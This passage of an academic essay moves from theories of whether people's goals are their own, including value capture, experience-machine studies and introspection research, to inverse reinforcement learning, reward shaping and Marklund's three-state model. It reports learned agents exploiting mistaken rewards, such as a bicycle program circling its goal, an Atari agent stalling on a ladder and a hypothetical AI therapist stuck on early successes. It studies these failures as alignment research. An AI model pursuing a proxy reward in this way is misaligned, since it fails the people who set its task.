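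Nguyen doubts that the medical school just needs a better measure, because he thinks the features that make a measure useful to an institution also make it a poor personal value. He draws on the historian Theodore Porter's comparison of two English units of land, the hide and the acre. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave them roughly equal livings, whereas ten acres each might have fed one family well and starved another. But only local people could tell how much land made a hide, while a distant official could administer acres because an acre is the same everywhere.

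A grade is a standard measure, like an acre. A teacher can write different comments for a future nurse and a future lawyer, but an admissions office can't sort thousands of comments in a spreadsheet. It needs a number that means the same thing to people who have never met the student, which is possible only if the number leaves out most of what her teachers know about her. Nguyen's argument applies even to institutions that don't want to control anyone, since a well-meaning charity also needs to collect and compare information across many offices.

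People are drawn to such numbers partly because they are easy to understand, and psychologists have found that people more readily believe what they can understand easily. A shared score also needs less explanation. The student can tell anyone that she came third in her year, but she might struggle to explain why an hour with a confused old man was the best part of her week.

The harm, in Nguyen's view, is a poor fit between people's values and their lives. He borrows from Elijah Millgram the idea that people try out goals and learn from how it feels to live by them, treating interest as a good sign and boredom as a bad one. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to climb ever harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home happy. He couldn't have made that change if difficulty had remained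 his only standard. In an interview quoted by Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he also recalls going into philosophy to think about the meaning of life, becoming obsessed with the rankings of journals and departments, and writing papers that bored him.

This argument doesn't imply that a captured value belongs to someone else. The abstract of Nguyen's preprint described capture as outsourcing a central part of one's autonomy, but in the published paper he explains that he gave up an earlier argument based on autonomy after reading philosophers such as Christman and Khader. He is undecided whether a better version is possible. He also accepts that captured people can be wholehearted, like a businessman who cares only about money and has never been happier in his work. Such a man would easily pass Frankfurt's test.

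### Can capture be good for people?

Ridge (2021) argues in *The Value of Value Capture* that a simplified value is sometimes better for a person than an accurate one. The paper's main example is someone at high risk of alcoholism who enjoys wine with dinner. Ideally they would drink now and then. But any single glass carries so little risk that it always seems worth having, and a long series of such decisions could ruin their life. They would be safer believing that a drink is never worth the risk, even though this is false. An app that counts their sober time to the minute and awards a token at each milestone may help them believe it.

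The example depends on how much of the future harm the drinker takes into account. Suppose each glass gives 1 unit of pleasure that evening and does 2 units of expected harm over the following years. A drinker who counts only a tenth of that harm compares 1 with 0.2 and pours the wine. After a thousand such evenings, they are 1,000 units worse off than if they had abstained. If they had counted all the harm and each glass had still been worth having, the whole series would have been worth having too. So a simple rule helps because people neglect later harm, not because a long run of fully considered choices goes wrong. Most people do neglect it, which is still a good reason to adopt the rule.

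Ridge concludes that "wrong values" can mean either false values or values that make a person's life go worse. Nguyen's criticism depends on captured values being wrong in the second sense. Ridge also admits that the facts may vary from case to case. Some evidence suggests that people who believe they are one drink away from disaster are more likely to binge after a single lapse.

Ridge was responding to Nguyen's 2020 book. In his 2024 paper, Nguyen already allows that capture may be worth its drawbacks. He recommends keeping standardised goals for purposes that need many people to cooperate, such as vaccination, and leaving goals in fitness or music to individuals and small groups. The two still disagree about review. Nguyen wants people to step back regularly and ask whether a measure still serves them, but Ridge's drinker is safer not reopening the question, because on any given evening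 they may find a good argument for a glass of wine.

In the 2020 book, Nguyen treated the language app Duolingo as a relatively safe game because learning a language is already a clear goal. Clare (2026), in *The Score by C Thi Nguyen review*, describes becoming obsessed with the app's points and putting the leaderboard ahead of learning. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that a clear goal offers less protection than Nguyen supposed.

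*The Score*, the book Clare was reviewing, came out in January 2026 and compares institutional measures with games. A chess player also takes on a ready-made goal and cares about it intensely, but only for an hour or so, and often for the experience of playing. As Rothfeld explains, Nguyen thinks that trying on goals this way enlarges people's lives, whereas institutional scores have no natural stopping point. The journalist Ian Leslie had found the earlier preprint persuasive but "slightly vague" about what values are (Leslie, 2023, in *Seduced By The Machine*). That vagueness matters because a score can dominate someone's reasoning as a terminal goal, as a means she has stopped checking, or as her idea of what success is, and each would need a different remedy. The book's subtitle is about how to stop playing somebody else's game, but near the end Nguyen writes, "It's incredibly hard, and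 I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, in *Book Review*).

### The student's goals under the four accounts

All four accounts allow that a goal can come from other people and still be fully one's own, but they disagree about what could make it less so. Suppose four things are true of the student. She wants to practise medicine, and has just learned what her parents said to her cello teacher. She has chosen family medicine after a career in surgery proved impossible with a small child. She wants to come top of her year, and judges her progress as a doctor by her rank. And she longs for her parents' approval but wishes she didn't.

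| Her goal | Endorsement | History | Adaptation | Value capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising medicine | Her own | Doubtful, because of the deception | Doubtful if she gave up music only because it seemed out of reach | No capture, since she has found her own way of doing it |
| Family medicine | Her own | Her own, since she knows how she came to choose it | Doubtful if she would return to surgery | No capture |
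| Coming top | Her own | Her own, since nobody deceived or forced her | No objection | Captured |
| Her parents' approval | Foreign | Depends on how they made her want it | No objection | No capture |

The accounts disagree most about the student's goal of coming top. She endorses it, knows how she came to have it and gave up nothing she had wanted. Only Nguyen would worry about it, because he thinks it suits her badly. She could agree with him and still insist that the mistake is her own. Her longing for approval, by contrast, is foreign by Frankfurt's test, but she may have lived with it since childhood, and her family and friends might think it more typical of her than anything she endorses.

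Saying that a goal is not one's own therefore seems to cover several complaints. If her parents deceived her, she has a grievance against them, whether or not medicine suits her. If the rota kept her out of surgery, the hospital should change it, whatever she now says about surgeons. If she has let her class rank define what makes a good doctor, she needs to work for a while without looking at it. And if she wishes she didn't crave approval, she may want help caring about it less.

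The discovery about her cello teacher also gives her a new choice. She might take up the cello again and find that she wants to leave medicine. Or she might be furious with her parents for a year but keep working at the hospice because she loves it. If Christman then asked whether she still felt alienated from the goal, she could honestly say no, although she will never approve of how she came to have it.

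## How can people find out what they want for its own sake?

The student kept working at the hospice after she learned how her parents had steered her, but she still can't say what she wants from medicine. At various times she has said she wants to help people, to please her parents and to come top of her year. Yudkowsky advised people to ask whether they would still want one thing without another. Philosophers have devised several ways to do this, and psychologists and market researchers have turned some of them into interviews and surveys.

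### Five tests

The simplest test is to keep asking "why do I want that?" until there is no further answer. The student, like Hume's man who exercises for his health, soon runs out of reasons. She wants to practise medicine to relieve dying people's pain and fear, and she can't say why pain and fear matter. By this test, she wants to relieve suffering for its own sake, and practising medicine is her means of doing it.

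The test shows how the student justifies her goals, which may not be why she wants them. People asked why they want something often take the question as a request to defend themselves. The student may like being the person frightened patients turn to. If she thinks this is vain, she will probably leave it out, and her chain of reasons will end with a more respectable goal.

G. E. Moore's isolation test is to imagine that a thing exists entirely by itself and judge whether its existence would be good. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore concluded that the most valuable things by far are affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty. A licence to practise medicine would be worthless by itself. But the student thinks one part of her career, an hour in which her company calms a frightened patient, would be good even if nothing came before or after it.

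Moore knew that judging things in isolation could mislead. The emotion people feel on hearing Beethoven's Fifth Symphony might be worth little without any awareness of the notes, yet it is an essential part of a very valuable experience. The test also works badly for things people value because of their history. *A Distinction in Value* counts a dress that belonged to Princess Diana as valuable for its own sake, but it would be an ordinary dress in a universe that had never contained her. Nor does the test answer the student's question, since Moore was asking what is good and she is asking what she wants. Roderick Chisholm later revised the test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to ask what attitude would be fitting towards a thing considered without its circumstances or consequences. This is easier than imagining a universe that contains only that thing, but it still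 concerns what people ought to value.

A third test is to imagine achieving the goal without its benefits. The student imagines practising medicine for low pay, with no prestige and with parents who don't care what she does, and finds she would still want to. She loses interest when she imagines that nothing she does makes any difference to her patients, but it isn't clear that this removes a benefit, since work that can't affect patients is hardly medicine. The test can also miss benefits that nobody thinks of removing. When she imagines a top mark that has no effect on her job prospects, she still wants it, so she concludes that she wants it for its own sake, though she may want it for some other benefit.

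A fourth test, meant to detect goals held for approval, is to imagine that nobody will ever know you reached the goal. If the medical school never told anyone else about her top mark, she would hardly care about it. The third test gave a different result, but the fourth is more informative here because the third removed only the job and left her classmates' admiration in place. She would still want to work at the hospice even if her patients forgot her by morning and her family thought she worked in an office.

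Secrecy does more than remove approval, though. She would have to lie to her parents for the rest of her life, and she might refuse for that reason alone. Some goals, such as being understood by a friend, are impossible to achieve if nobody knows about them. The test also can't show whether she wants approval as a means or for its own sake, because secrecy removes the approval in both cases. She may still imagine how impressed people would be if they knew.

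The last test is to imagine getting the same benefits another way. Suppose a new drug, which any nurse can give, relieves dying patients' pain and fear as well as the student could. If she wanted to practise medicine only to relieve suffering, she should now be equally happy to play the cello. Instead, she is glad for the patients but disappointed for herself. This suggests that she wants something about practising medicine for its own sake, even though it looked like a means when she kept asking why.

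She may want to be the one who helps but have been too embarrassed to admit it earlier. Or she may regret training for so many years for nothing. To find out which, she can imagine that the drug had existed when she was seventeen. If she would have chosen music without hesitating, her disappointment is probably about the lost years. If she would still have looked for work that let her sit with frightened people, she probably wants that for its own sake.

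Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, shows that people's willingness to accept a substitute for something doesn't reliably indicate whether they value it for its own sake. Someone may enjoy a song on the radio for its own sake and be just as happy to hear it again a few minutes later. In another example, Candace loses a ring that her partner inherited from a grandmother. She cares about the ring only because it makes her partner feel connected to the past, but no other ring would do.

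### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known removal test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They wouldn't know that none of it was real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use the machine, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. In his 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of their lives, and other people can use the machines too, so nobody has to refuse in order to help them.

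In 1903, Moore imagined a similar case in which a person spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, none of it real. He thought a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and people existed.

Most philosophers would refuse Nozick's offer. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 respondents said they would not enter the machine or leaned that way, and 13% said they would enter or leaned that way. But people may refuse because they prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the offer. He asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine and could now leave it. He told some nothing about their real life, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and others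 that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), tested Nozick's offer and several variations on students. In one variation, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. Participants chose what would be best for Boris from then on. Rach Cosker-Rowland, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* (2017), repeated this variation but made the two lives equally happy. Weijers, in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), offered American adults a machine that was much more enjoyable than normal life. In one version, all their family and friends were already in machines of their own.

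| Scenario | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described (De Brigard) | about 24 | 46% |
| Already in a machine, really a prisoner (De Brigard) | about 24 | 87% |
| Already in a machine, really a millionaire (De Brigard) | about 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy in both (Cosker-Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
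| More enjoyable than normal life (Weijers) | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines (Weijers) | 101 | 68% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* contrasts the 13% of De Brigard's students who chose reality with the large majority who refuse Nozick's offer. But that 13% comes from the version in which real life is in prison, and people may well prefer an illusion to prison even if they care about reality. The Monaco version is better evidence, because half the students turned down a life that was real and luxurious. In another version, De Brigard told students that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

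De Brigard attributed these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates the bias with an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other. Only about 10% accepted. But the bias explains only part of the difference between Nozick's offer and Boris's choice. According to Weijers's later analysis, removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12.

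The Boris result also doesn't show that people want only pleasure. Someone could want both pleasure and a real life, and think the machine offered enough extra pleasure to make up for losing reality. Cosker-Rowland's version removed the extra pleasure, and 73 of the 81 participants then chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If many had been indifferent, they would probably also have split fairly evenly between the two lives.

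A more serious problem is that in this version Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality. Even if someone is 95% sure that only pleasure matters to how well Boris's life goes, the remaining 5% is enough to make reality the better choice. The study therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, or think it may deserve some, but it doesn't show how much. To measure that, an experimenter would have to make the machine gradually more pleasant and see when each person switched.

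Relationships explain part of people's reluctance to enter the machine. When family and friends had already gone into their own machines, the share who would enter rose from 42% to 68%. This is a problem for the view that people refuse because they care about reality in general, but it doesn't show that people want only pleasant experiences. In both versions, the machine offered convincing copies of the people they loved, so those who changed their minds had apparently wanted the real people, a goal the machine can't satisfy. The other 32% still refused when those people were out of reach.

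Many people also failed to imagine the scenario as described. Of those who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's study, 34% gave reasons that ignored its terms, such as a worry that the machine might not work. Others mentioned duties to their families, although Nozick had tried to exclude these. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality failed to accept the scenario as described, as did 39% of the non-philosophers who chose it. We learn little from a test that removes a benefit if the person imagining it assumes the benefit is still there.

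Small changes can also remove something other than what the experimenter intended. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that gives people pleasant experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% chose the machine and 53% the pill. Unlike the machine, the pill changes how people feel without replacing the world they perceive, so a person who takes it keeps their real friends and job but gives up having feelings that suit their circumstances.

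Philosophers who use the experience machine to decide what makes a life good have reason to discount a mere preference for the status quo, but that preference may be part of the answer when the question is what a person wants. A father who wouldn't exchange his children for happier, better-behaved ones wants those particular children in his life, and he isn't misjudging how pleasant his life would be with the others. Few people care about a mug in that way. If people still preferred their own lives after learning about status quo bias, that would be better evidence that they want those lives for their own sake.

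The student refuses the machine because she wants real patients to be calmer, much as a mother wants her son to be safe and not only to believe he is. But the machine doesn't help her decide whether she wants patients to feel better or wants to be the one who helps them, because neither would really happen in the machine.

### Interviews and surveys

Market researchers use the first of the five tests in a method called laddering. An interviewer asks what someone likes about a product, then why that matters, and keeps asking why until the answer is something general. In a well-known 1988 guide, Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman describe a woman who prefers flavoured crisps. They taste strong, so she eats fewer of them and doesn't get fat, which gives her a better figure and helps her self-esteem. If someone gets stuck, the interviewer may ask what would happen if the product lacked the feature.

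The researchers then combine many people's ladders into a map. With 50 to 60 people, they typically draw a link only if at least three to five people mentioned it. The map helps a company see why its customers buy crisps, but a chain on it may not match any one person's reasons. Some people may have linked crisps to weight, and others weight to self-esteem. The method also encourages people to finish with a lofty value, because the interviewer keeps asking until they do. Someone who just likes the taste might say so at the start and then invent the rest.

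In Rokeach's survey, people rank values without tracing the chain of reasons behind them. In 1968 Rokeach gave it to a national sample of 1,409 American adults. Both men and women ranked a world at peace first among the terminal values, followed by family security and freedom, and ranked honesty first among the instrumental values. Ranking makes people choose, which is useful because almost everyone approves of all the values on the lists. But a high rank doesn't show that someone wants a thing for its own sake. A father might put family security second because he values it in itself, or because he couldn't enjoy anything else without it.

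Rokeach had decided in advance which values belonged on each list. In a study published in 1992, Shalom Schwartz examined whether the division appears in people's answers. More than 9,000 people in 20 countries, most of them teachers or students, rated the importance of 56 values as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz mapped the values, placing two close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. He and Wolfgang Bilsky had earlier used Rokeach's survey and found separate regions for terminal and instrumental values. In the larger study, the two kinds were mixed together. Freedom, from the terminal list, was near curiosity, from the instrumental one, because both express a wish to think and act for oneself.

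This result is stronger evidence against Rokeach's lists, which separate conditions of life from ways of behaving, than against the distinction between means and ends. The maps also show which values go together across many people, but they don't show why a particular person holds a value. Two students could both give honesty the top rating, one because it keeps her out of trouble and the other because she thinks she owes people the truth.

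The mathematician Spencer Greenberg designed a more direct test of people's intrinsic values, which his organisation Clearer Thinking offers online. People first read an explanation of what it means to value something for its own sake, then say which things they value that way, including things that concern themselves, people close to them and the world at large. Greenberg reports that most people have several intrinsic values.

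Explaining the distinction first is an advantage over Rokeach's method, because people who haven't thought about it may list money as an intrinsic value. But each answer still depends on the third test, in which the student would have to imagine her goal without its benefits. If she forgot to remove her classmates' admiration, she would still mistake her top mark for an intrinsic value. People who seek out a website about their values may differ from those who don't, so their answers are a poor guide to everyone else's.

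### Can people report what they want?

All these methods assume that people can recognise their own ends when a question is clear enough. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they do things, and give explanations that merely sound plausible. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was the most popular, chosen by 40%, while 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them.

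The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, but they weren't necessarily wrong about what they wanted. They presumably wanted good stockings, and position affected which pair seemed best. The student could know that she wants to be a surgeon without knowing that her uncle's remark first made her think of surgery. The study therefore casts more doubt on what people say about their reasons than on what they say about their goals. The same doubt applies to people's reasons for refusing the experience machine, which Weijers acknowledges they may have invented.

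Looking for reasons can also change what people choose. In 1993, Wilson and colleagues asked some students to explain why they liked or disliked several posters, and then let them take one home. These students chose different kinds of posters from students who hadn't explained anything, and were less satisfied with their choices three weeks later. Perhaps they found it easier to say something good about a funny poster than about a painting they would enjoy living with. The student may have the same problem if she lists reasons to choose between medicine and music, because the benefits of medicine are easier to put into words.

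Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more surprising failure in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some who missed the swap explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

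Most people care more about their moral views than about a brief preference between strangers' faces, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and a colleague tried a similar trick with a survey of moral opinions. After 160 people had filled it in, the experimenters secretly reversed the meaning of two statements and asked them to explain their answers. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first marked. Even so, a person may hold an opinion about a survey statement much more loosely than a goal they have pursued for years, and the student would notice if someone told her that she had always wanted to be an accountant.

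Asking other people may not help the student, because they tend to see their own values in her. In 2014 research by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, participants were more likely to attribute a change to someone's "true self", the person they supposedly are deep down, if it was a change for the better rather than for the worse. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes expressed the true self, in line with their own moral views. So the student's friend on the ward may tell her that deep down she is a healer, while her cello teacher may tell her she is really a musician. She may make the same mistake about herself. If she approves of wanting to relieve suffering and disapproves of wanting admiration, she will be tempted to call the first her real goal and the second a passing weakness, though both may be terminal.

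These studies suggest that she is probably better at noticing whether she still wants something in an imagined case than at explaining why. She also has more reason to trust an answer that stays the same when she asks herself on a different day, reverses the choice or imagines advising a stranger. She may also learn from what she actually does that her answer was wrong, though inferring goals from choices has its own problems.

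### Finding a goal or forming one

The tests also assume that there is already an answer to find. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius argues that discovering one's values and deciding what to value are often parts of the same process. People start with vague or conflicting concerns, and they clarify or change them as they try things, talk to others and interpret what they feel. When the student asks whether she wants patients to be comforted or wants to be the one who comforts them, there may be no answer until she has thought about it.

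Some experiments suggest that answering questions about values can change them. Rokeach told students at Michigan State University that their fellow students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Months later, those who had heard this ranked equality higher than before and were more likely than a comparison group to respond when a civil rights organisation invited them to join. They may have discovered that equality already mattered to them, or begun to care about it because the inconsistency bothered them.

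Johansson and colleagues found in 2014 that choice blindness could also change preferences. People who were given the photograph they had rejected, and accepted it as their own choice, were more likely to prefer that face when they chose again. Such a preference seems less trustworthy than those of Rokeach's students, who had true information about other people's rankings and could think about it. Even if finding out what one wants and forming that want are one process, it can go badly when someone is deceived, exhausted or under pressure to please the person asking.

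*Preference discovery* (2025) reports an experiment that helps show the limits of discovering one's own tastes. The researchers gave online participants fictitious goods and decided in advance how much each good was worth to them. Participants started with only guesses and had to learn their preferences by trying the goods. They eventually learned most of their preferences but not all, and they tried fewer new goods as time went on. Participants could be right or wrong about their preferences because the researchers had set the values and trying a good didn't change them.

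The student's values may change as she tests them. If she spends a month playing in the quartet and then a month at the hospice, she might learn something about what she already wanted, but each experience might also make her want that activity more. She could end up loving the hospice and never know whether she would have loved the quartet as much if she had tried it second.

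## Can an agent's terminal goals be read off from its choices?

Someone who doubts the student's account of her goals could ignore what she says and watch what she does. Economists often work this way. In the 1940s Paul Samuelson developed a theory of consumer behavior based on revealed preference, the idea that rational people's choices show what they prefer. If a shopper could afford either tea or coffee and buys coffee, her choice shows that she prefers coffee. Economists can infer this without asking her for a reason, which she might invent to flatter herself.

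Amartya Sen, another economist, objected that the same choice can come from different motives. The student may stay late on the ward because she cares about a patient, because she hopes the consultant will notice, or because she would rather not spend the evening with her parents. Some behaviour doesn't even show what a person prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that someone who fails to achieve a goal they could have achieved may not have wanted to fail.

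In the example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice shows that she prefers vegetables, and everything she expects to follow from eating them, to ice cream and everything she expects to follow from eating that. It doesn't show whether she likes the taste of vegetables or wants to be healthy.

### Reward and value

Formal models describe Alice's two possible motives with two functions. A reward function gives each state or action a number for how good it is in itself, so it represents the agent's terminal goals. A value function gives each state a number for how much reward the agent can expect from that state onward. Later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now.

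An agent that looks ahead judges an action by both:

worth of an action = its reward now + γ × the expected value of the state it leads to

Here γ is the discount for one step of delay, 0.9 in the example. The agent compares these sums, so its choices reflect reward and value together. A visit to the dentist can have the highest sum even though its reward is negative.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and computer scientists infer rewards from behaviour. Both fields commonly use a model in which small random influences sometimes tip a choice, and the odds of taking one option over another depend on the difference between their total rewards. If Alice takes vegetables at nine lunches out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2, on a scale set by the size of the random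 influences. All 2.2 could come from taste, or she could dislike the taste by 1 and expect better health worth 3.2. Watching another thousand lunches would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise, but wouldn't show how much of it comes from taste and how much from health.

An observer can even explain everything an agent does without attributing any instrumental goals to it. Rawat and Rust describe a "trivial estimator" that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. These rewards fit the agent's behaviour perfectly. The value function is then zero everywhere, so under this explanation the agent never acts for the sake of what comes later, and a person who goes to the dentist does so because they like being there.

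Value also depends on what the agent believes. Researchers can infer beliefs if they already know the goal. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that professional tennis players want only to win the game, and used the players' choices of serve direction to infer how they thought each direction affected their chances. To infer goals, researchers often assume instead that people's beliefs are accurate.

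In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give an example in which an observer mistakes an instrumental goal for a terminal one. A woman wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. She prefers that it leave the grid on the left because she wrongly thinks it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. An observer who knows that the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes that she knows it too, will conclude that she wants the robot on the left for its own sake.

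### Paying for progress

A program that earns a reward only when it reaches a distant goal may take very long to find it, so programmers often add rewards for the steps along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. In their method, potential-based shaping, the programmer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives this extra reward:

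γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it reaches a state with a high potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this doesn't change the best policy, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. Over two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

because the terms for s₁ cancel. The same happens to every state in between on a longer journey. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The second depends only on where the agent started, so it changes the total for every policy by the same amount.

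Shaping therefore preserves the agent's ranking of all policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Learning the agent's second and third choices as well as its first wouldn't help an observer tell the shaped rewards from the original ones. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

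Suppose Alice gets 10 from being healthy, 2 from the taste of ice cream and nothing from the taste of vegetables. If vegetables always make her healthy, ice cream never does and there is no discounting, vegetables are worth 10 to her and ice cream 2. A second Alice gets 7 from being healthy, 3 from the taste of vegetables and 2 from the taste of ice cream. Each food is worth the same to her as to the first Alice, so both always choose vegetables. The second Alice's rewards are a shaped version of the first's, in which eating vegetables has a potential of 3.

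The two Alices would choose differently if a new pill made everyone healthy whatever they ate. The first would value ice cream at 12 and vegetables at 10, so she would switch to ice cream. The second would value ice cream at 9 and vegetables at 10, so she would keep eating vegetables.

The shaping formula, taken strictly, also allows a third Alice whom no experiment could distinguish from the first. She gets 3 from eating vegetables, then values her health at 7 if it came from vegetables and at 10 if it came from anything else. With the pill, ice cream is worth 12 to her and vegetables 10, exactly as for the first Alice. *Calculus on MDPs* reaches the same conclusion for any environment, because the extra reward belongs to the move from one state to another. Rawat and Rust, who attach rewards to states and actions instead, find that rewards which fit the same behaviour in one environment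 can predict different behaviour in another. The third Alice isn't much of a worry in practice, since it is hard to say what it would mean to value one's health less because it came from vegetables.

### The three-state model

Potential-based shaping is safe because the agent later loses any extra reward it gains. Many programmers have left out this offsetting loss. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 program that earned rewards for steering a bicycle closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal, collecting rewards forever without arriving. Under potential-based shaping, some moves in a loop can still earn extra reward, but, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, no policy can raise its total by looping.

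A learner that infers goals from people's choices can make the same mistake by treating a means as an end. Marklund and colleagues built a very small model to find out how much harm this does. It has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, here 0.01, and leads to the instrumental state.
- The instrumental state has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal state.
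- The terminal state has a reward of 20. The agent then returns to the common state.

The person who sets the task wants the highest average reward per step, which means always trying to move on. A round takes an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the learner wrongly assigns the instrumental state a reward of 1 but has everything else right. By its estimates, a full round earns 21 over 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 a step. The learner therefore stays there and actually earns −1 a step.

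| What the agent does | True average per step | Average the learner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps going round | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays in the instrumental state | −1 | 1 |

No policy could do worse than −1. A much smaller error would have the same effect, since any credit above 20/101 (about 0.198) makes staying look better than going round. But the result depends on how hard it is to get back to the terminal state. If attempts to leave the common state succeeded one time in 15, a round would take only 17 steps on average and would seem to earn 21/17, or about 1.24, per step. A learner with the same mistaken credit of 1 would then keep going round, which is the right policy.

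Shaping would have avoided the trap. If the learner earned 2 for entering the instrumental state and lost 2 for leaving it, it would gain nothing by staying, and a full round would still earn 19.

The learner's mistake is natural because the instrumental state has a low reward but a high value. Being there saves an average wait of 100 steps, each worth about 0.19 on average, so the state is worth about 18.6 more than the common state. Anyone who understands the task will be pleased to see the agent arrive there, and an observer who mistakes that pleasure for a reward will estimate the state's reward at far more than 0.2.

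Marklund and colleagues proved three theorems about this. They define a learner as conflating reward and value if its reward function is a mixture of the true reward function and the value function, ignoring differences in scale and starting point. By the first theorem, a learner with any share of value in the mixture, however small, ends up earning −1 a step if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. With the numbers above, a mixture of 7% value and 93% reward is enough.

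The second theorem concerns a common method of learning rewards from people's comparisons of two short sequences of events. The method assumes that people prefer the sequence with more reward. Suppose they also consider the value of the state each sequence ends in. If both sequences are a single step from the same state, the reward at the start cancels, and the choice depends only on which end state has the higher value. With unlimited comparisons of this kind that together link all the states, the learned reward function becomes the value function plus a constant.

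Under the third theorem, this learner ends up earning −1 per step in the three-state model whenever the terminal reward is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), where ε is the chance of leaving the common state. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is only about 1.01.

The first and third theorems apply only to this model. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever large rewards are hard to revisit and an agent can easily stay in states that are promising but unrewarding. They haven't proved this, and they admit that real learners will rarely mix reward and value as neatly as their definition requires. With longer sequences, the method in the second theorem would learn some blend of reward and value.

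Something similar happened in 2018 when Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but one program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value the first short success might keep asking for one minute forever, particularly since it would get no more reward from a cured patient.

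Marklund and Van Roy propose a better way to interpret comparisons. Their learner fits two functions at once, one for the reward along the way and one for the value that the person assigns to the end state. If a chess player keeps preferring positions without the opponent's queen, the learner would assign a high value to those positions and a reward only to winning. They proved that, under two assumptions about how people make comparisons, any pair of functions that fits all the comparisons has the right reward function, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. One assumption is that people picture the future in the same way after every sequence they compare. The proof also relies on comparisons between sequences that start in different places, which an observer can't collect just by watching someone's choices.

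### An agent that may be irrational

Each Alice so far has been good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of that person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal. These explanations, for example, fit everything that Alice does:

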